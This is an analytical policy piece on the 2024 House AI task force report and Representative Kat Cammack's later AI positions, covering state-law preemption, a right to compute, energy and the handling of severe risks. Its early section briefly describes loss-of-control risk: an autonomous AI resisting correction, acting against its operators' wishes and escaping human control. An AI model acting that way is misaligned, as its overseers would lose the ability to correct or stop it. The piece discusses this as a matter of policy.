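### Severe risks and loss of control

The Center for AI Policy, a group that works on catastrophic risks from AI, commended the report but had "serious reservations". It found the word "catastrophic" only once in the report, in a footnote. It also objected that the task force had not discussed advanced AI agents escaping human control, and had implicitly assumed that AI would never be able to coach terrorists or rogue states in making weapons of mass destruction.

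The word count is poor evidence, because members can take a danger seriously without using that word. The complaint about weapons also seems too strong, since people who were sure that AI could never help make them wouldn't ask anyone to evaluate the threat. But the Center was right to worry about how soon the threat might become real. When Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025, five months after the report, it could no longer rule out that the model would meaningfully help people with basic technical training make such weapons, so it added extra safeguards that depend on the model being closed.

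The omission of loss of control is more serious. A system working toward a goal on its own might resist correction or act against its operators' wishes, and people might be unable to stop it. The recommendation to keep humans involved in significant decisions doesn't cover this risk, because it addresses people relying too heavily on a program's output and depends on their being able to overrule it. Chilson praised the report for rejecting "AI doom" scenarios. If the task force disagreed with the Center, explaining why it thought such scenarios unlikely would have been more useful to Congress than leaving them out.

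### Models that belong to no sector

The main gap in regulation by sector is that some risks, including loss of control, come from a general-purpose model before anyone puts it to a particular use. A person might ask the same chatbot about chest pain and about a debt. The Food and Drug Administration's authority over medical software depends largely on what the maker intends it for, so it may not cover a chatbot sold as a general assistant. The financial regulators supervise lenders and debt collectors but not the chatbot's developer, which leaves no agency responsible for the model itself.

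Fazlullah came close to this objection when she said that the task force's "ex-post, sector-based approach" was insufficient for AI safety. (*Ex post* means after the harm.) She wanted transparency requirements and safety measures early in development, when a developer can fix a flaw once for everyone who uses the model. Under a purely sectoral system, every hospital and bank that builds on the model would have to find the same flaw without access to the developer's training data or test results.

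Supporters of the sectoral approach can reasonably reply that some existing law already crosses sectors. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices in most of the economy, and people injured by a product can sue its maker. They can also argue that a single AI regulator would have to judge everything from tractors to mortgages, and would know less about each than the existing agencies do. The task force also wanted more research on how to evaluate AI systems and better technical standards for them, which would help every agency.

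But the Federal Trade Commission and the courts mostly act after something has gone wrong, and developers can ignore a voluntary standard. The reply is persuasive against moving all AI regulation into one new agency, but less so against a narrow law that requires developers of the most capable models to test them and disclose the results, while existing agencies continue to supervise how the models are used. The Center for AI Policy went further, proposing a Frontier AI Administration that could issue its own rules. The task force's principles would allow either the law or the agency, since members accepted that truly new problems may need new frameworks. But the Center pointed out that members gave little detail about how or when Congress should create such frameworks.

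### How people received the report

Most critics began with praise and objected mainly to what the task force had left undone. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, which studies the concentration of power in the AI industry, was harsher. She said the members had described many harms but offered "few meaningful policy recommendations" to address them, and that the report leaned heavily toward adopting AI even where its benefits were unproven. These groups had been lobbying on the subject and responded quickly, so their statements are better evidence of what each group wanted than of the report's quality.

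In February 2025, Kudrin and colleagues gave a longer and more neutral account in Lawfare, a site on law and national security. They thought the task force had gone further than the Senate's May 2024 policy roadmap, which critics had faulted for lacking specific proposals. But they doubted the report would shape what Congress did, because the incoming Trump administration insisted on light-touch regulation. The requests for better-staffed regulators and protections against discrimination were probably most at risk, since regulating by sector and in small steps suits such an administration well.

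In the joint release, Johnson and Jeffries repeated much of what they had said at the launch. Some members also issued their own statements, including Don Beyer (D-Virginia), Yvette Clarke (D-New York) and Valerie Foushee. Beyer called the recommendations "timely, productive, bipartisan", according to Barnabi in *House Task Force on AI releases 273-page report of policy recommendations*.

No statement by Cammack about the report has turned up. A post on X or a remark to a reporter is easy to miss, so the lack of one isn't evidence of what she thought of the report.

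## What Cammack said and did on the same questions after the report

In April 2025, four months after the task force delivered its report, Representative August Pfluger of Texas appointed Cammack to chair the new Emerging Technologies Task Force of the Republican Study Committee (RSC). Pfluger chaired the RSC, the largest caucus of conservative Republicans in the House. Obernolte, who had chaired the 2024 task force, became Cammack's vice chair.

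### The Emerging Technologies Task Force

The new group covers AI alongside blockchain, biotechnology, robotics, quantum computing and 5G. Pfluger promised "bold proposals" and comprehensive legislation, according to The Floridian, and Cammack spoke of innovation, economic growth and keeping the United States ahead. Neither mentioned guardrails in the statements The Floridian quotes, whereas Johnson and Jeffries both had in 2024.

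The 2024 members wanted all 24 signatures, which probably helps explain why their chapter on preemption ended with a request for a study. Cammack's one-party group can agree more easily because it doesn't need any Democrats to sign its proposals. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, where Republicans held 53 seats in 2025, so a proposal that only Republicans support will usually fail there.

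It's hard to tell what the group has produced. In July 2026 its web page, the Republican Study Committee's *Emerging Technology Task Force*, contained only a biography of Cammack that doesn't mention AI, and no report or bill in the group's name has turned up. Cammack has said that her priority as chair is to educate members and their staff, because people without a basic understanding of a technology have "really no business trying to regulate it". The group may therefore have done more work than the public record shows, since private briefings leave few public traces.

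Some people wanted the bipartisan work to continue. In Nextgov/FCW's *House AI Task Force member optimistic Congress will move on group's recs* (2025), Don Beyer, a Democrat who had served on the 2024 task force, called its recommendations "a great running start" for Congress. The Center for AI Policy asked for a second round in *Congress Should Renew the Bipartisan AI Task Force* because it thought the first report's conclusions were "non-committal and high-level".

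### A national standard

Cammack gave the fullest account of her views since the report in an interview with the podcast "Regulating AI". The American Bazaar's summary of the interview is undated but links to an article from 13 August 2025, so the summary probably appeared that month or later. The interview took place no earlier than April, because Cammack was already chairing the RSC group.

Cammack said that AI was "not just interstate commerce" but global, and that Congress was therefore obliged "to establish a national standard". The 2024 task force had only asked Congress to study the existing rules. She objected to the patchwork of state laws, which a federal minimum standard would leave in place, so her argument works only if the national standard overrides at least some stricter state laws. The American Bazaar doesn't record her saying which ones.

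Her main reason was the one she had given in 2024, that heavy rules keep small firms out of the market. This time she named OpenAI and Google as the companies that would benefit, and said extreme regulation would end up "protecting the space for them".

Marc Bhargava, an investor at General Catalyst, gave a House subcommittee a first-hand example in May 2025 (transcript in Hendrix, 2025, *US House Subcommittee Hosts Hearing*). A digital asset company he had founded operated in several states and struggled to compete with a larger rival because it didn't have the lawyers to deal with each state's rules. But at the same hearing, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute pointed out that small developers often build on large companies' models and need to know more about those models. If a state made OpenAI disclose how it had tested a model, a startup using that model would gain information without taking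 on any new duties. Whether a state law hurts small firms depends on whom it burdens, and Cammack's argument is strongest against laws that put the same duties on everyone.

### The right to compute

Cammack also suggested a "national right to compute law", which she thought would give people enough flexibility to compete. The 2024 task force did not recommend such a law.

Montana passed a Right to Compute Act in 2025, which Frazier and Cotton (2026) discuss in *Should AI Laws Be Subject To A Higher Standard?* as a way to protect access to AI. Under the act, government restrictions on people's ability to own or use computing resources for lawful purposes must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. American courts apply a similar test to many laws that restrict speech, and the government often loses.

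For example, a state might require a license for anyone who uses more than a certain amount of computing power to train a model. Courts normally uphold business regulations if the legislature had any rational reason for them. Under a right to compute, the state would have to show that the license served a compelling interest, such as preventing a biological attack, and that a narrower rule wouldn't be enough.

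A federal version could apply this test to federal agencies and all fifty states, but a later Congress could override it by passing an AI law.

It's doubtful that such a law would level the playing field as Cammack hoped. OpenAI and Google use far more computing power than any startup, so they would have the most to protect. A licensing rule that applied only to the largest models would burden big companies but not startups, and a right to compute would give those companies a way to challenge it.

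The idea goes further than the report in another way. The task force saw too little evidence to restrict open models in 2024 but left room to do so later. A right to compute would still allow such restrictions, but the government would first have to prove they were needed, possibly before anyone had good evidence about a new danger.

Cammack also used the interview to promote her REINS bill, including its review of 20% of existing rules. The bill fits awkwardly with the task force's sector-specific approach, which relied on agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration to adapt their rules as AI changed. Under the bill, those agencies' most important new rules would need a vote in both chambers.

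### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 House Republicans added a moratorium on state AI laws to their budget bill. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Republicans used the budget bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority.

The moratorium would have left in place laws that apply regardless of the technology used, as Thierer of the R Street Institute, who supported it, told the subcommittee. Colorado couldn't have enforced its AI law, but a rejected job applicant there could still have sued under the state's ordinary discrimination law.

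Cammack voted for the bill twice that month. On 14 May the Energy and Commerce Committee approved its part of the bill, including the moratorium, by 30 votes to 24. The committee's 30 Republicans and 24 Democrats split along party lines, so she was one of the 30. On 22 May the House passed the whole bill by 215 to 214, and Cammack voted for it.

A vote for the House bill is limited evidence of a member's view on the moratorium, because the bill was mostly about taxes and spending and members had to accept or reject all of it. The Center for American Progress Action's *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments' Ability* nevertheless treats the vote as one against local control of AI data centers. With a margin of one vote, Republican leaders were pressing members hard to accept the bill. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterwards that she hadn't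 known the moratorium was in it and would have voted no if she had.

Cammack can't easily make that excuse, because the moratorium came from her own committee. She voted for the package in May with the moratorium in it, and again on 3 July after the Senate had removed it. Evidently neither its inclusion nor its removal mattered enough to her to oppose the package. Her call for a national standard is better evidence of what she thinks about state laws.

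Both parties cited the 2024 report in the argument over preemption. At a hearing on 9 April, Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, asked for a single federal standard that would preempt state laws. Obernolte replied that this was a conclusion "we completely agree with" and pointed to the report's preemption chapter, according to the transcript in *US Lawmakers Probe AI's Role in Energy and Climate* (Iyer, 2025). Six weeks later Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, used the same chapter against the moratorium, and his reading is closer to the text. He noted in a statement that the task force had recommended a study and had advised Congress to define precisely what any preemption covered.

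Official records list Cammack as present at two of the House Energy and Commerce Committee's three AI hearings that spring. The committee's *Converting Energy into Intelligence* lists her on 9 April, and its *AI in the Everyday* (2025) lists her on 4 June, when an excerpt from the preemption chapter was entered into the record. The committee's *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (2026) doesn't list her at the 21 May hearing, although she belongs to the subcommittee that held it. Her absence means little, because Pallone missed that hearing too. He was arguing about the budget bill in another committee, and a colleague read his statement.

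### The case for state laws

The simplest argument for keeping state AI laws is that they already exist. Kim Schrier, a Washington Democrat, named Florida among the states whose laws already protected residents from harmful uses of AI, and said that Congress should "first pass essential national protections and then deal with preemption". Pallone's examples of state laws included laws against election deepfakes. These deepfakes were Cammack's most urgent worry in 2024, and Congress still hadn't passed a law on them when she voted for a bill that would have paused state AI laws.

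Supporters of the moratorium had evidence of a growing patchwork of state AI laws. John Joyce, a Pennsylvania Republican, said that state legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills since January. Most bills never become law, so this figure overstates how many laws companies have to follow. Better evidence is that Jared Polis, the Democratic governor who signed Colorado's law, later supported a federal moratorium.

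The two sides also disagreed about whether a pause would help Congress act. Obernolte said "I would love to see this be months, not years", and defended the ten years as a way to get everyone to negotiate. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, thought it would give Congress another reason to delay. Trahan's argument is more convincing for a long pause, because technology companies had the most to gain from a national law that replaced state laws, and a ten-year moratorium would have given them much of that benefit in advance. A pause of a year or two would have left them with a reason to negotiate.

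### Preemption since July 2025

The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove the moratorium. State attorneys general from both parties had opposed it, as had many consumer groups, according to Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws*. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that House Republicans tried again that autumn. They failed to get the moratorium into the annual defense bill.

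President Trump backed the cause in November, saying the country "MUST have one Federal Standard". In December he signed an executive order on state AI laws (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). A president can't repeal a state law, so the order relied on indirect methods such as lawsuits by the Justice Department. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework for legislation, which "does not change the law" (Morgan Lewis, 2026, *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center of*).

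By then Obernolte was saying that the 2025 moratorium had never been a long-term solution (Route Fifty, *AI moratorium was never a 'long-term solution,' lawmaker says*, 2026). In June 2026 he and Trahan, who had called the moratorium a giveaway to the tech industry, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes it as a bipartisan proposal that would also make some existing federal programs permanent.

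The draft would stop states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, but would let them regulate what happens once a model is in use, according to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. For example, a state could still punish someone who used a deepfake to mislead voters, but it couldn't require a developer to test its model during training. This is much closer to the precision the 2024 task force recommended than the moratorium was.

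Four other members joined Obernolte and Trahan in releasing the draft, including Scott Franklin, another Florida Republican from the 2024 task force. Cammack wasn't one of them, according to ArcaMax. She may still support it, since members often wait for a finished bill. St. George (2026) reported in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* that Congress was still debating in mid-September and no vote was likely soon.

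### Power, farms and hospitals

The 2024 task force expected AI data centers to strain the electricity grid, and recommended research, better forecasts of demand and early planning for new power plants and lines. Cammack also told the podcast that AI's energy needs were enormous. She said "you're not going to do it off of solar and wind" and called for using every energy source.

Cammack is right that the need for power is large. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, told the April hearing that data centers would probably need another 29 gigawatts by 2027 and 67 more by 2030. A typical American nuclear plant supplies about one gigawatt. But she dismisses solar and wind too quickly. David Turk, a former deputy energy secretary under Biden, said that solar, wind and storage made up 93% of the power joining the grid that year, and that a backlog of orders for gas turbines was delaying new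 gas plants. Julie Fedorchak, a North Dakota Republican, replied that solar and wind seem cheap when the costs of transmission lines and backup generation are left out. That's a fair point about cost, but it doesn't address the delay in building gas plants.

The task force also recommended that the customers who benefit from new power infrastructure pay most of its cost. If a utility spends $100 million on a substation for a data center, it can charge the data center or spread the cost over every household's bill. If it spreads the cost and the data center closes after five years, households will still be paying for the substation. Ocasio-Cortez, who had also served on the task force, raised this problem in April. In The American Bazaar's summary, Cammack links energy to national security and investment but doesn't discuss who should pay. By September 2026 the House was preparing to vote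 on a bill to shield residents from data center costs.

Cammack gave the podcast two examples from farming. "See and spray" machines use cameras and AI to examine each plant "in milliseconds" as they cross a field, so a farmer can spray only the weeds. Robots can pick specialty crops, such as fruit and vegetables, which need a lot of labor.

Cammack expected the savings to reach consumers eventually. They would probably be small, because farmers receive only about 16 cents of each dollar that Americans spend on food. The task force was also optimistic about AI on farms but put more emphasis on the lack of reliable rural internet as an obstacle. A spraying machine can recognize weeds without a connection, but a farmer needs one to download updates or send field data to an adviser. Cammack has long supported rural broadband, so she and the task force probably disagree very little about this.

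Cammack said that AI in medicine can "read your scans and pick up on things that may have been missed" and could fill gaps in rural care. The task force's healthcare chapter also predicted faster diagnosis and less paperwork. But it called for safeguards that don't appear in The American Bazaar's account of her remarks, including checks that AI tools work safely where they are used and standards for legal liability when they fail.

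Rural hospitals show why the safeguards matter. A clinic without a radiologist has the most to gain from a program that reads scans, but it has nobody on site who is likely to notice when the program misses a tumor. Schrier, a pediatrician, told the subcommittee that there were no pediatric standards that would make it safe to rely on AI to interpret children's X-rays and MRIs.

### Bias and severe risks

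Cammack was still worried about political bias in language models, but her example was now Google's Gemini instead of ChatGPT's poem about Pelosi. She called Gemini "one of the most disastrous rollouts we've seen". In February 2024 Google stopped Gemini from making images of people after it produced historically false ones, such as racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War. Google said it had tuned the program to show a range of people and hadn't allowed for cases where that was plainly wrong.

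In 2024, Cammack told FedScoop that users should expect truthful answers. After the report, she saw "extreme bias on both sides" and wanted developers to find a "sweet spot" between them, which is a different standard. Gemini's images of German soldiers were wrong because they were historically false, and a compromise between two slanted pictures of the German army could also be false.

Cammack has said much less about severe risks. On the podcast she worried about a "Wild West", and about "doomsdayers" who wanted to shut everything down. But many people who fear a catastrophe, including those at the Center for AI Policy, ask for measures short of a shutdown. The 2024 report recommended that the government monitor a range of risks, and listed Cammack's committee, Energy and Commerce, among those that should consider legislation.

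The politics of severe AI risk had shifted by the summer of 2026. That June, Trump signed an order asking some AI companies to let the government review their most advanced models before release. The same week, a safety group complained that Obernolte and Trahan's draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

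Lieu, who co-chaired the 2024 task force, said in July that he was "still freaked out by AI" and that it had accelerated faster than he thought possible. He added that he couldn't name a single law with AI guardrails that House Republican leaders had passed that term (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Lieu criticizes GOP colleagues for lack of strategy on AI*, 2026). This was too harsh, because the House had passed the Take It Down Act in 2025, which makes websites remove sexual deepfakes at the victim's request. But that law doesn't deal with the dangers of advanced models.

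No 2026 statement by Cammack on severe AI risk has been found. Her "doomsdayers" remark probably dates from summer 2025, and it doesn't show what she thinks of a Republican president asking to see AI models before their public release.
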